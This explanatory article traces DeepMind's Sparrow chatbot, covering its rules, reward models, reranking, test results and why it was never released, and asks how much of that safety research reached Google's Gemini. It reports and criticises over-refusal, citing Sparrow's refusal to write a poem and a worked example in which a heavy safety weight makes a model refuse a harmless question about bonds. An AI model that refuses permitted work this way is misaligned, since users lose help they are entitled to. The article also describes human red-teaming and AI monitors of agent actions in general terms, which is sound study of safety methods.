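# How much of DeepMind's safety research reached Google's shipped chatbots, from Sparrow to Gemini

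## What were Sparrow, LaMDA, Bard and Gemini, and what would it mean for research to reach them?

Sparrow was a research chatbot that DeepMind, a Google-owned artificial intelligence laboratory in London, described in a paper in September 2022. DeepMind used human feedback to train it to follow a list of written rules, and never released it. Google announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023. Bard ran at first on LaMDA, a model from a different part of the company, so Google launched a chatbot based on other work although DeepMind had already published a method for making chatbots safer. Gemini, which came after Bard, is the family of AI models behind Google's current chatbot, also called Gemini.

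Safety research here means work on keeping AI models from doing harm, from abusive or dangerous answers today to the possible misbehaviour of far more capable systems later. Outsiders can only partly determine how much of DeepMind's safety research ended up in Google's products, because that depends on what happened inside the company. Google publishes research papers and reports on its models, but the two do not always refer to each other.

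### The laboratories and the models

Until 2023 Google had two large, separate AI research groups. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google for around $650 million in 2014 and continued to run it from London. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, and Brain was part of Google Research, the company's wider research division. Then OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google off guard, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* (2026), a Reuters report that also gives this early history.

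On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind and Brain into one unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. In a message to staff published that day (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis asked for greater speed and close work with Google's product divisions. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. Before the merger, a DeepMind result had to pass from one organisation to another to enter a Google product. Afterwards the safety researchers and many of the people building Gemini had the same management. This gave safety research a more direct route into Gemini, though it doesn't prove that any of it was used.

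Google presented LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, in May 2021. DeepMind introduced Sparrow in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla, one of its earlier language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, then renamed Bard "Gemini" in February 2024.

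The newest models belong to the Gemini 4 series. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, and Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, according to a second post on Argon. He introduced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) on 28 October and a cheaper one for complex work in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports that Neon already replaces Argon. A fourth model, Hydrogen, handles quick everyday tasks and now answers questions in Google Search worldwide, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Two voice models followed on 2 December, one for conversation and one for translation, and Mynavi News' *Google、音声AI「Gemini 4 Live」を提供開始* (2026) reported that both are free to use. Google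 releases models so quickly that a statement it made about a 2023 Gemini model cannot be assumed to apply to the models people use now.

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, when Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Both men co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so if Gemini lacks Sparrow's methods, the reason is unlikely to be that Google DeepMind's leaders didn't know about them.

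### How developers make a chat model

One of Sparrow's rules was "Do not offer financial advice", followed by a note that general questions about investment were fine. Under this rule, Sparrow should not advise a person who asks "Should I move my whole pension into this company's shares?" A chatbot that confidently says yes, knowing nothing about the person, could cost them their savings. Sparrow could still answer "What is the difference between a share and a bond?", which is basic textbook material. The two questions share much of their vocabulary, so they are hard to separate.

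**Pretraining** comes first. Developers run an enormous collection of text through the model and adjust the model in small steps so that it better predicts what comes next. *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) explained that the collection for the original Gemini models held web pages, books, code, images, audio and video, and that the developers filtered out some harmful material beforehand. A model fresh from this stage has learned only to predict, so it can continue either question as a web page might. It might follow the pension question with a sober paragraph or a stranger's hot tip from a forum, because both are plausible continuations.

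Everything after that is **post-training**, which turns a text predictor into a usable and safer assistant. It usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which developers collect example questions with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. The example response to the pension question might decline to recommend the shares and explain what an adviser would need to know first. The response to the bond question would just explain the difference. With enough examples, the model learns a pattern it can extend to new questions. But developers can't write an example for every question, and imitation teaches the model little about how much worse one answer is than another.

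Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so developers also ask people to rate the model's answers, then train a second model, the **reward model**, to predict the ratings. Glaese and colleagues used two rating tasks. In one, raters picked the best of several possible replies. In the other, raters were given one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. Deliberately trying to make a model misbehave is called **red teaming**. A model's **rule violation rate** is the share of test conversations in which it breaks a stated rule. The researchers used the choices between replies to train reward models for preference, and the rule-breaking attempts to train one that estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule.

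In the last step, **reinforcement learning**, the chat model generates replies, the reward models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure, from the ratings to the adjusted model, is called **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**. Developers can also use ratings without RLHF. LaMDA's developers also had people label replies against individual rules, but they relied on supervised learning and on ranking candidate replies. Glaese and colleagues noted this difference in their paper.

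Training against harm can also make a model refuse too much, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a developer scores each reply like this:

score = preference − *w* × estimated probability of a rule violation

The preference term is how much raters would like the reply, and *w* is the weight the developer puts on safety. Real systems use more complex formulas, and the numbers below are invented.

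| Question | Reply | Preference | Estimated violation | Score, *w* = 1 | Score, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | Recommends the shares | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Pension | Declines | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bond | Explains the difference | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bond | Declines | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a weight of 1, the right reply scores higher in both cases, so the model declines the pension question and answers the one about bonds. With a weight of 2, it declines both. Refusing the bond question is an **over-refusal**, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. The heavier weight caused this only because the reward model overestimated the chance that a plain explanation of bonds would break the rule. It put that chance at 30%, perhaps because most of the investment talk in its training data came from people trying to extract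 advice. With the correct estimate of zero, the explanation would have scored 0.8 at any weight. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can raise the weight in an afternoon, but making the reward model more accurate takes new ratings and careful rules.

The rule violation rate alone cannot show whether a chatbot refuses too often. A chatbot that declined every request would never give financial advice, so its violation rate on that rule would be zero. Glaese and colleagues therefore plotted violations against how often raters preferred the model's replies, and included a rule requiring Sparrow to answer the user's question.

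### Where research can enter a product

The steps above are the most familiar place to apply safety research, since a new method can change what the model learns. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes several candidate methods from Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that at least matches humans at most cognitive tasks.) One is debate, in which AI systems help people judge answers by giving feedback on them. A change to training reaches every product that uses the resulting model, but different products may use different versions. The Gemini Team made two post-trained variants of the first Gemini models, one for Google's own chatbot and one for outside developers, so a safety method could in principle be present in one and missing from the other.

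Research can also be applied in systems around the model, without changing the model itself. A filter can block the pension question before it reaches the model, or withhold the reply. For systems that take actions, Dragan and colleagues proposed a monitor, a second AI system that checks for actions that conflict with the developer's aims. When the monitor is unsure about an action, it rejects it or flags it for review. The user may see only a refusal, with no way to tell whether it came from the model's training or from a filter. The same research can also be used both in training the model and around it. Glaese and colleagues used their reward models during reinforcement learning and again when Sparrow was answering, to pick the best of several candidate replies.

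Finally, research may help decide whether a model is released and with what protections. Google regularly tests Gemini for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and its **Frontier Safety Framework**, a policy first published in 2024, covers how it tests for severe risks and chooses safeguards. The Gemini Team had already described impact assessments and safety evaluations that came before decisions to deploy the first models. Such a test can delay a launch or lead the company to add protections even if it changes none of the model's answers, and in that sense the researchers who designed it have affected the product.

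In each of these cases, the question is whether the research affected the **production model**, the version that customers use. Researchers often run experiments on a research model or on an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. A paper can therefore report a success "on Gemini" for a version that nobody outside Google ever used.

### Grading the evidence

Google does not publish its full training recipe, so claims about what reached a product need to be graded by the strength of their evidence. The highest grade is **documented use**, which means Google says that it uses a result. For example, the Gemini Team wrote that they chose the amount of training data for their largest models by following the approach of a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. That DeepMind paper introduced Chinchilla, the model underneath Sparrow, and concerns how to divide a computing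 budget between a bigger model and more data. The paper is not safety research, but its use in Gemini is clearly documented because the developer named both the result and the models that depend on it.

A **matching method** is weaker evidence. A report describes the same technique as a research paper but doesn't say where the technique came from. A match should count for more when the method is unusual. The Gemini Team reported that they filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, but cited no research for it. In 2021, a DeepMind group led by Johannes Welbl had tested models trained on filtered text. Google may have taken the idea from them, but almost anybody would think of filtering bad text out of a training set. A match on RLHF is also weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published work on it before the Sparrow paper.

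The remaining grade is **no public trace**, which means nothing public connects the research to a product. Dragan and colleagues presented MONA (Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval), a training method that rewards a model for short-term results while an overseer judges whether each step makes sense for the long run. It aims to keep an AI system's long-term plans understandable to people. They did not say that Google trains Gemini this way, so MONA stays in this grade unless Google says it does or a report describes a matching method. Google may still be using it. The lack of a public link is modest evidence against use, and stronger evidence when Google has listed its safety methods in detail and left the method out.

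Claims about a model's safety are not enough to grade a piece of research. Google says that Neon passes 99.2% of an internal test of honesty in agents, according to The Free Press Journal, and that it keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse. Both claims may well rest on good research, but neither identifies it.

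## How did Sparrow work, and what did its tests show?

Sparrow started as Chinchilla, with its 70 billion adjustable parameters, plus about a page of text. Glaese and colleagues wrote this text as a sample conversation between a user and a polite, well-informed assistant, and placed it before every real conversation. Chinchilla had learned to continue text, so it continued in the assistant's style. In the sample, the assistant dates the French Revolution, denies having a father because it is a computer program, and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor. This technique, called prompting, changes nothing inside the model, but the prompted Chinchilla rarely produced harmful language unless provoked. The researchers trained Sparrow from this prompted model and also used it as the baseline in their tests.

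### Rules that a rater could apply

The researchers wanted Sparrow's replies to be helpful, correct and harmless. Those words are too broad to guide a rater, so the researchers broke them down into 23 short rules.

| Group | Rules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Harmful generalisations about groups; microaggressions, meaning subtle slights against marginalised groups |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Threats, insults, sexual aggression, attacks on identity, other hateful language |
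| Posing as a person | 4 | Claiming a body, a human life history, or feelings and opinions; building a relationship with the user |
| Misinformation | 7 | Implausible statements, assumptions about the user, claims to have acted in the real world, conspiracy theories, and medical, legal or financial advice |
| General harm | 1 | Any statement that could harm the user or someone else |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Making sense, staying on topic, answering the question, not repeating itself |

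The researchers based the helpfulness rules on failures they saw in the prompted model. They saw too few failures to do the same for most of the other rules, so they drew on published work about harmful language and asked an in-house legal expert about the rules on advice. Each rule had to make sense on its own because a rater would see a different one in each conversation.

To test whether specific rules were worth using, DeepMind's researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. In half of them, raters tried to make the model break one named rule. In the other half, raters tried to make it say anything harmful, and their instructions listed the possible harms. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules. They agreed with each other more about specific rules (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is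 what chance would produce. Naming a rule also led people to problems they would otherwise have missed. For instance, raters with the general instruction seldom tried to get financial advice from the model, even though it was on their list.

The general rule still covered harms that the specific rules missed. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up such harms, including advice on poisoning people and failures to point suicidal users to a helpline. These are serious gaps for a public chatbot, but the researchers wrote the list to test a method and never meant it to be complete.

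### Evidence beside the reply

A rater who doesn't know the tallest building in the European Union can't tell whether Sparrow has named the right one. The researchers took their solution from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that Jacob Menick and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite supported its answers with quotations. Software checked that each quotation matched the source word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer. Menick's group trained a reward model on those judgements, then used it to choose among candidate answers and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The group also let GopherCite decline a question when confidence in the answer was low.

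GopherCite handled one question at a time. Glaese and colleagues adapted the idea to conversations with follow-up questions. Sparrow could write a search query, which software sent to Google Search. The software returned a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page, and Sparrow wrote its reply with that fragment as input. A rater saw the reply and the fragment side by side and recorded whether the reply was plausible and whether the fragment supported it.

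The conversion reduced the evidence available for each reply. GopherCite picked its quotation out of a longer passage, but Sparrow's limited input already had to hold the prompt and the whole conversation, so each reply drew on a single fragment. Sparrow could not compare websites, and the researchers did not examine whether the websites were trustworthy.

### What the reward models learned

For most of the preference ratings, raters compared four replies, two written with search evidence and two without. Their choices therefore indicated both which reply was best and whether searching had been worthwhile. The researchers collected nearly 50,000 comparisons and reused about 23,000 more from GopherCite. They used these to train the preference reward model to score each reply, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters would choose one reply over the other. A reply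 that scores one point higher than another should be chosen about 73% of the time.

DeepMind's researchers collected 14,576 adversarial conversations to get data on rule-breaking. The rule reward model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule throughout. A single model covers all the rules because the rule is part of its input.

Glaese and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary safety classifier, trained on the same conversations to detect only whether something was wrong. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-based model ranked them correctly about 85% of the time and the ordinary classifier 77%. With half the training data, the rule-based model reached 81%, still higher than the ordinary classifier with all of it. Needing less data matters because someone has to provoke and read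 every harmful example in the training set.

### Choosing among eight replies

When a user sent Sparrow a message, the system wrote eight candidate replies and showed only one. It wrote four without searching. For the other four it wrote two search queries, took two results for each, and based one reply on each result. The reward models then scored all eight, a step that researchers call reranking. The formula was:

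score = e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*a*) × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the reply's preference score, *a* is the average preference score, and each *r* is the estimated probability that Sparrow has kept one of the *n* rules. The fraction on the left is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The right-hand part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the *n*th root of their product. One low score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average.

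Suppose there are three rules and two candidates, with invented scores.

| Reply | Preference relative to average | Preference term | Rule scores | Geometric mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.73 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Raters would like A better, but it probably breaks the third rule, so Sparrow shows B. If Sparrow took an ordinary average of the rule scores, A would win, 0.51 to 0.48.

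The protection gets weaker as the list of rules grows. Suppose A scores 0.95 on 22 rules and 0.3 on the last. Its geometric mean is 0.90 and its total is 0.66, so it easily beats B. Even if the last score were 0.01, meaning that A almost certainly breaks that rule, A would still win by 0.57 to 0.48. A developer who wanted a few rules to be absolute would need a different formula, or a separate filter for those rules. Glaese and colleagues expected that going to hundreds or thousands of rules would take further work on reward model design. Judging by this arithmetic, the formula for combining the models' scores would probably need work too.

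### Training the model itself

The researchers both reranked Sparrow's replies and trained the model to write better ones. Reranking adds computation to every reply, because the system writes eight and discards seven, whereas training takes a lot of computation once and adds none afterwards.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on material they already had. The model learned to imitate the replies that raters had preferred, along with its own replies from adversarial conversations in which it had done well and broken no rule. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each reply:

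reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The researchers first put the preference and rule scores on a common scale so that neither would outweigh the other. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, since otherwise it could learn to repeat one high-scoring reply.

Sparrow's training conversations began with questions from a public collection, real exchanges that the researchers had cut off partway, or questions that Chinchilla wrote to provoke bad behaviour. To get Chinchilla's questions, the researchers asked it for lists of, say, "medical" or "sexual" questions to put to someone. Sparrow then wrote both sides of the conversation, user and assistant, for up to 12 turns. This self-play let the model practise on far more conversations than people could have supplied. As the model improved, raters tested the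 new version, and the researchers used their ratings in the next round of training.

The researchers also trained versions with parts of this recipe missing, and left out search and reranking to isolate the effect of training. When they rewarded preference alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the model broke rules more often. Adding either the rule reward or adversarial conversations to the training reduced violations. The version with both had the fewest, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted model. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone building a product, since a company that trained only for what people like would have made its chatbot less safe.

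### What was new

Few of Sparrow's individual components were new. LaMDA could already look things up, and its developers had written safety objectives much like Sparrow's rules. But according to Glaese and colleagues, LaMDA's developers didn't use the separate labels for each objective when reducing or measuring violations. In April 2022, Anthropic, another AI company, described an assistant it had trained with reinforcement learning. Its raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness broadly, a single reward model represented all their feedback, and the assistant cited no outside evidence. Anthropic also trained it on single replies to conversations that people had already held, whereas Sparrow trained on whole conversations it held with itself.

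Sparrow's contribution was to combine reinforcement learning with a reward model that checks one named rule at a time, and to show raters the evidence. The rule-based reward model is the most distinctive part, so it is the most useful one to look for in later Google systems.

### How often people could break the rules

In the main safety test, paid raters tried to get each model to break a particular rule. Sparrow did so in 8% of these conversations. Glaese and colleagues showed the prompted model's rate only as a bar in a chart, but DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), put it at roughly three times Sparrow's, or about one conversation in four.

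The test behind the 8% figure covered only 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out general harm and the four on helpfulness. It counted only violations of the rule the rater was targeting, so a conversation that broke a different rule would pass. The same rater judged whether the trick had worked, and the researchers dropped cases where the rater was unsure. But every conversation was an attempt to trick the model, so people asking ordinary questions would presumably see a violation rate far below 8%.

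A model could do well on this test by refusing everything, so the researchers also measured how much people liked the replies. They took 200 opening messages, half from the public collection of questions and half from people they had told to ask Sparrow factual questions. For each message, raters chose among replies from the model under test, a prompted baseline that always searched and a baseline that never did. Sparrow with reranking had the best combination of results on the two tests. Reinforcement learning and reranking each improved the results, and using both improved them further.

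But factual questions are an easy test of over-refusal. When a user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, Sparrow replied that it was not human and "not creative at all". The researchers published the exchange and commented that training for harmless, informative conversation removes other abilities. They found no loss on a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but such an exam doesn't include requests for poems or borderline requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

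### Supported is not the same as true

When a question called for facts and Sparrow offered evidence, raters judged 78% of its replies both plausible and supported by that evidence.

| Model | Plausible and supported | Replies judged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 61% | 1,983 |
| Prompted, chooses when to search | 70% | 174 |
| Prompted, best of eight | 71% | 345 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight | 76% | 364 |
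| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of eight) | 78% | 220 |

The gain over the model that always searched is large, and the samples are big enough to trust it. The eight-point lead over the prompted model that chose when to search is less certain because those two figures come from few replies. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little here, since fine-tuning with reranking did almost as well without it. It made more difference to raters' preferences. Sparrow also agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether a reply needed evidence.

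Raters also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on 121 of GopherCite's own test questions. They judged 59% of GopherCite's answers and 54% of Sparrow's to be plausible and supported, a gap well within the margin of error. In direct comparisons, they preferred Sparrow's answer 63% of the time, even though GopherCite was larger and slower and chose each answer from 16 candidates, compared with Sparrow's four.

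These figures don't measure how often Sparrow was right. When asked for Shakespeare's most performed play, it named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and said that theatres had staged it 118 times. The fragment displayed with the answer contained the same claim, but on the full web page, 118 was a count within a sample of 1,000 productions. A rater who saw only the fragment would have had good reason to approve a wrong answer.

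Glaese and colleagues checked truthfulness separately, in a small test. Raters held 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search, and some of the researchers who had helped build Sparrow then fact-checked the claims. They judged 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, against 63% for the prompted model. The raters were not trying to elicit false answers, and the researchers said that anyone who tried would find them easily.

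### Five rules that training did not help

Training reduced violations of most rules, but not those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. In one conversation, a rater who claimed to have been slapped asked how to sue. Sparrow found a legal website and explained how to seek damages, and the rater marked the legal advice rule as definitely broken.

That case fits one explanation that Glaese and colleagues suggested. Search often turned up convincing support for medical or financial advice, and sometimes for stereotypes, because they had not blocked forums. So search made Sparrow more accurate on facts but also gave it plausible support for replies that broke its rules. Another explanation is that many of the people who rated preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

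The researchers also pointed to a shortage of data, since they had protected raters by limiting how much harmful material each would face and letting them skip upsetting tasks. The rule against claiming feelings had 4,302 ratings, while stereotypes had 546 and microaggressions 515. A shortage of data can't fully explain the failures, though. Medical advice had 1,168 ratings and legal advice 1,022, while financial advice, which is not among the five failures, had 1,013. Threats, with 517 ratings, and sexual aggression, with 284, are not among them either. The researchers offered all of these explanations as hypotheses and did not test them.

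Failing these rules is a serious problem for a public chatbot because people often ask chatbots medical and legal questions. The average failure rate of 8% across 18 rules doesn't show how Sparrow did on the rules that mattered most to those users.

### Bias that no single reply reveals

A chatbot can follow the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still be biased. For example, it might never claim that women make poor scientists but rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. No rater looking at one conversation could mark that as a violation, so neither reward model would learn to penalize it.

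Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with existing sets of questions. One of them, BBQ, includes short scenarios that leave out the fact needed to answer, so the correct reply is "I don't know". The prompted model got 87% of these right. After reinforcement learning the figure fell to 65%, mainly because the model had become more likely to guess, and its guesses tended to follow the stereotype. Its average bias score, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no bias in either direction, doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The score rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

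The researchers did not establish why training had this effect. Raters may have preferred replies that gave an answer, in which case the training that made Sparrow more helpful also taught it to guess. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the prompted model declined every BBQ question when it had no worked examples, so the researchers first showed the models five questions with correct answers.

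Results on pronouns were less dramatic. In one set of sentences, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. In another, training left the bias about the same. Both the prompted and the trained model were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted a stereotype about men's and women's jobs.

### Raters are not the public

All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree, and about 81% were white. They had to pass comprehension checks before the researchers used their ratings, yet they agreed on the best of three replies only 67% of the time. Such disagreement tends to average out over tens of thousands of ratings, but a shared blind spot does not, so this is a narrow group to rely on for deciding what counts as a subtle slight against a minority.

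The public would also behave differently from the raters, who spent only a few minutes on each assigned rule. Some users would try for weeks to break a released chatbot and share the methods that worked, while others would be in real distress and take its advice. Users would also write in many languages, and DeepMind acknowledged that its work covered only English. The tests don't show whether the 8% rule-breaking rate would have been higher or lower under those conditions.

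The method could not address every danger, because rules and ratings can only correct faults that a person can spot in a conversation without much help. Glaese and colleagues aimed for "correct" replies rather than "honest" ones because nothing in their training addressed honesty directly, and they thought privacy would need protection during pretraining as well. They also wrote that their rules needed substantial expansion and refinement before real-world use.

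## Why was Sparrow never released?

DeepMind explained in 2022 why it was not releasing Sparrow yet, but neither it nor Google has publicly explained why Sparrow was never released. The reason can only be inferred from a few interviews, a press report with an unnamed source, and the order of events.

### What DeepMind said in 2022

The Sparrow paper doesn't discuss a release decision. The closest it comes is a warning by Glaese and colleagues that their rules were not ready for real-world use. That warning would have applied even if Sparrow had followed every rule.

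In its September announcement, DeepMind called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept" and gave no release date. It wanted experts, users and affected groups to help write a better set of rules.

Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher and one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because "it has a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He said of possible business uses, "We're not close to there."

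Irving also described the work that remained. A fuller set of rules would probably need a hierarchy, with general rules above details about particular cases. Sparrow would have to work across languages, cultures and dialects, and give the same answer in Spanish as in English. He also thought DeepMind's researchers couldn't decide the rules alone, so someone would have to design a process for involving outsiders.

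In the same article, Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, questioned the reliance on fixed rules. He thought they would miss rare and sensitive cases and be hard to scale, and he preferred a system that learned its rules and adjusted them over time. If he was right, a longer list of rules would not have been enough to make Sparrow ready for release.

### The private beta

Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, sounded more willing a few months later. In TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), a profile dated 12 January, he said DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow that year, meaning a trial version for a limited group of users. TIME reported that DeepMind was taking its time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said.

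That reason is slightly odd, because the Sparrow of September 2022 already showed a web page excerpt beside its factual answers. Perhaps DeepMind wanted citations that the public could rely on. A single excerpt could mislead, as it did in the answer about Shakespeare's most performed play. But neither Hassabis nor TIME said what was still missing.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT prompted the idea of a beta. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalled interviewing Hassabis for TIME in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The published passage compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so that comparison must have been added after the interview. Hassabis may have mentioned the beta in November or in a later exchange.

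Demis Hassabis gave fuller reasons for caution at Davos in January, in an interview with a Swiss newspaper (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). Asked about Google's planned rival to ChatGPT, he said that invented answers don't matter much in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but they do when someone wants medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns, so an error rate of zero would be very hard to reach. He didn't mention Sparrow, though its training had failed to make it follow some rules better, including the one on medical advice. He again suggested that the company might start with a beta.

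Sparrow's prospects seemed unchanged for a while after Google announced Bard on 6 February. On 2 March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still forecast a wider release that year and reported that DeepMind was developing Sparrow's ability to cite references. However, Axios attributed the release plan to TIME, which had reported only that DeepMind was considering a private beta. The merger with Google Brain followed on 20 April. No beta is known to have appeared before or after the merger.

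In a second interview with TIME later in 2023, Hassabis confirmed that "we didn't release Sparrow in the end as a stand-alone model," but gave no reason. He said the company had used what it learned from Sparrow about making models follow rules, and that it had cut an error rate from 10% to 1%.

This claim is hard to interpret. The interviewer had asked about invented facts, and Hassabis answered partly about rule-following, so the 10% could refer to either. It is close to Sparrow's published 8% rule violation rate, but he didn't say that he was starting from that figure or which model and test he meant, and he didn't name a product. His statement is good evidence that Google DeepMind reused Sparrow's lessons internally, but much weaker evidence that those lessons had reached a production model. He said the difficulty was reducing errors without making the model less lucid, creative and fun.

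### Testing the explanations

Safety faults are the only explanation DeepMind gave for not releasing Sparrow, and a convincing one for 2022. Irving's remark about biases and flaws fits the published test results. Holding back was also normal at the time. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, AI companies were generally cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

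Safety is a less convincing explanation for why DeepMind never held a private beta. A small trial can reveal faults before the public finds them, and Hassabis proposed one while he was openly worried about errors. If the fall from 10% to 1% was a real improvement in Sparrow's kind of rule-following, the case for a trial was stronger by the time he confirmed that Sparrow would stay unreleased. DeepMind had an internal ethics committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had debated whether to publish the Chinchilla research, since it could help less careful companies build stronger models. TIME reported no such debate about releasing Sparrow.

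The cost of running Sparrow might explain why it was never released, but nobody involved has given that reason. If the full system checked all eight candidate replies against all 23 rules, it needed 184 rule scores per message, plus the preference scores. That would be expensive with millions of users but probably manageable with a few thousand invited ones. DeepMind could also have released a simpler Sparrow with reranking turned off, since reinforcement learning improved it even without reranking. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for why DeepMind released no version at all.

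DeepMind also had no consumer product to put a chatbot in. *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, an article on the news site The Decoder, described DeepMind as mainly a research institute whose technology Google then built into products. A research laboratory would have had to set up the customer support, moderation and complaint handling that a public chatbot needs, though a private beta needs much less of this. DeepMind had also shared its research with outsiders before. According to the company, hundreds of thousands of scientists had benefited from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

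The lack of a product may have mattered more after the merger, because Hassabis could then reach a much larger audience through Google. He told TIME that Google had six products with more than two billion users each and another 15 with at least half a billion. So he had little to gain from building a separate product for Sparrow. This is an inference from his enthusiasm for Google's products, which he didn't link to the decision about Sparrow.

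Some commentators suspected that Google was protecting its reputation and its search business. The Decoder argued that a chatbot spreading lies or hate speech would hurt Google more than OpenAI, which had far fewer users. It gave more weight to the financial risk, because Google earns money from ads on its search pages and even a profitable chatbot could leave the company worse off if it drew people away from them. When Axios raised the suspicion that Google had held back its chatbots to protect Search, Hassabis denied it and said, "it's about being responsible". His denial is weak evidence, since he would probably have said the same either way.

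Worries about Search can't easily explain why Sparrow stayed unreleased after February 2023, when Google had accepted those risks with Bard. They might help explain only why Google held back its chatbots in 2022. The same worries could also have been a reason to release Sparrow. The Decoder suggested that Google might launch a commercial chatbot through DeepMind so that, if chatbots started to replace search engines, the replacement would belong to the same parent company.

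The Decoder's *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition* summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, from before Google Brain and DeepMind merged. Each had wanted to build its own rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, but each project would have needed enormous computing power. A person familiar with the situation said the two had "little choice but to work together". They had started on Gemini only weeks earlier, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT.

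Of the possible explanations, the shift to Gemini best fits how the Sparrow project ended. By spring 2023 Google already had a public chatbot, and its two laboratories were working together on a stronger model to compete with GPT-4. Releasing Sparrow would have meant supporting a second chatbot, built on a model from early 2022, while its developers were needed elsewhere. This explanation would also fit Hassabis's phrase "as a stand-alone model", which he followed immediately with the claim that the company had reused the learning. But The Information's source was explaining only why the laboratories joined forces, and nobody has said on the record that Gemini replaced Sparrow. DeepMind may never have formally cancelled the release. It had only been considering a beta, and a plan at that stage can lapse when the people behind it move to something else.

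### Caution or a missed chance

The case for caution is that DeepMind knew in September 2022 that its own raters could still trick Sparrow into breaking rules, including those on medical and legal advice. Other companies' experience soon showed that such worries were reasonable. Axios listed several chatbots that their developers had taken down or restricted for producing false information, emotional outbursts or threats. DeepMind had described Sparrow's faults in a paper, so it would have had little excuse if it released the system and those faults hurt someone.

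Keeping Sparrow private out of caution gave the public limited protection, because people used other imperfect chatbots anyway. ChatGPT arrived ten weeks after the Sparrow paper, and Google then launched Bard.

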